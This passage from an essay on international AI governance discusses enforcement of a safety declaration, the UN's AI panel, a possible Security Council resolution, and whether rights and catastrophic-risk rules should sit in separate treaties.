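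Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that they would "never work" without regulators to follow up. Some signatories may not want common regulators. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain plans to put AI high on the G20's agenda when it chairs the group in 2027, which would be a chance to bring in the United States and China, both of them members.

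The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in 2025, but neither can enact a ban of either kind. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who write an annual report for policymakers but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance cannot adopt binding rules.

The panel can still change the debate. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that it warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack. Two days later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, went further and asked every country to license AI systems immediately, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements.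 Countries could do this without a treaty, though a small country that excluded a company would lose that company's products and might not change the company's behaviour.

The Security Council could also bind every state without waiting for ratifications. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to prohibit AI systems that help such groups. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, but the United States has said it wants to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. The Council is much less likely to restrict mass surveillance by governments, since its permanent members would be restricting themselves.

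### Would rights end up in the weaker treaty?

Rights advocates can object that separate treaties would leave their protections in the weaker one. Heads of government would attend summits on frontier AI and pay for inspectors, while surveillance would get an under-funded conference and national reports. Ministers could also tell voters they had dealt with AI. The record so far supports this worry. Nine governments agreed on a text about loss of control within four months of the Hugging Face attack, while the rights convention has one ratification after two years.

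Splitting an agreement into two treaties can let states join only the one that suits them, as happened with human rights. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and later decided to turn it into two treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic and social rights. Both came into force in 1976. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second. But over 170 states have joined each treaty, so most countries are formally committed to both sets of rights.

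Defenders of separate treaties can reply that combining the lists would not strengthen the protections for rights. The governments that insisted on a national security exemption in the Council of Europe's convention would insist on it in a joint treaty too. If they lost, some would refuse to sign, and the treaty would not bind them. A rights treaty also depends less on the great powers than a treaty on catastrophic risk does, because it protects people in the countries that join even if the United States and China stay out, as the mine treaty does.

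The reply is convincing about membership but weaker about money and attention, which a separate rights treaty would have to win for itself. Negotiators could reduce that problem by linking the treaties. A treaty on frontier AI could commit its members to negotiate on surveillance, pay for staff who serve both treaties, and forbid its inspectors to collect data on the public. The link would need careful wording, since the promise in the Biological Weapons Convention set no deadline for a chemical treaty. A firm date would help rights advocates hold governments to their commitment, though a state that opposed the surveillance ban would probably try to remove the date.
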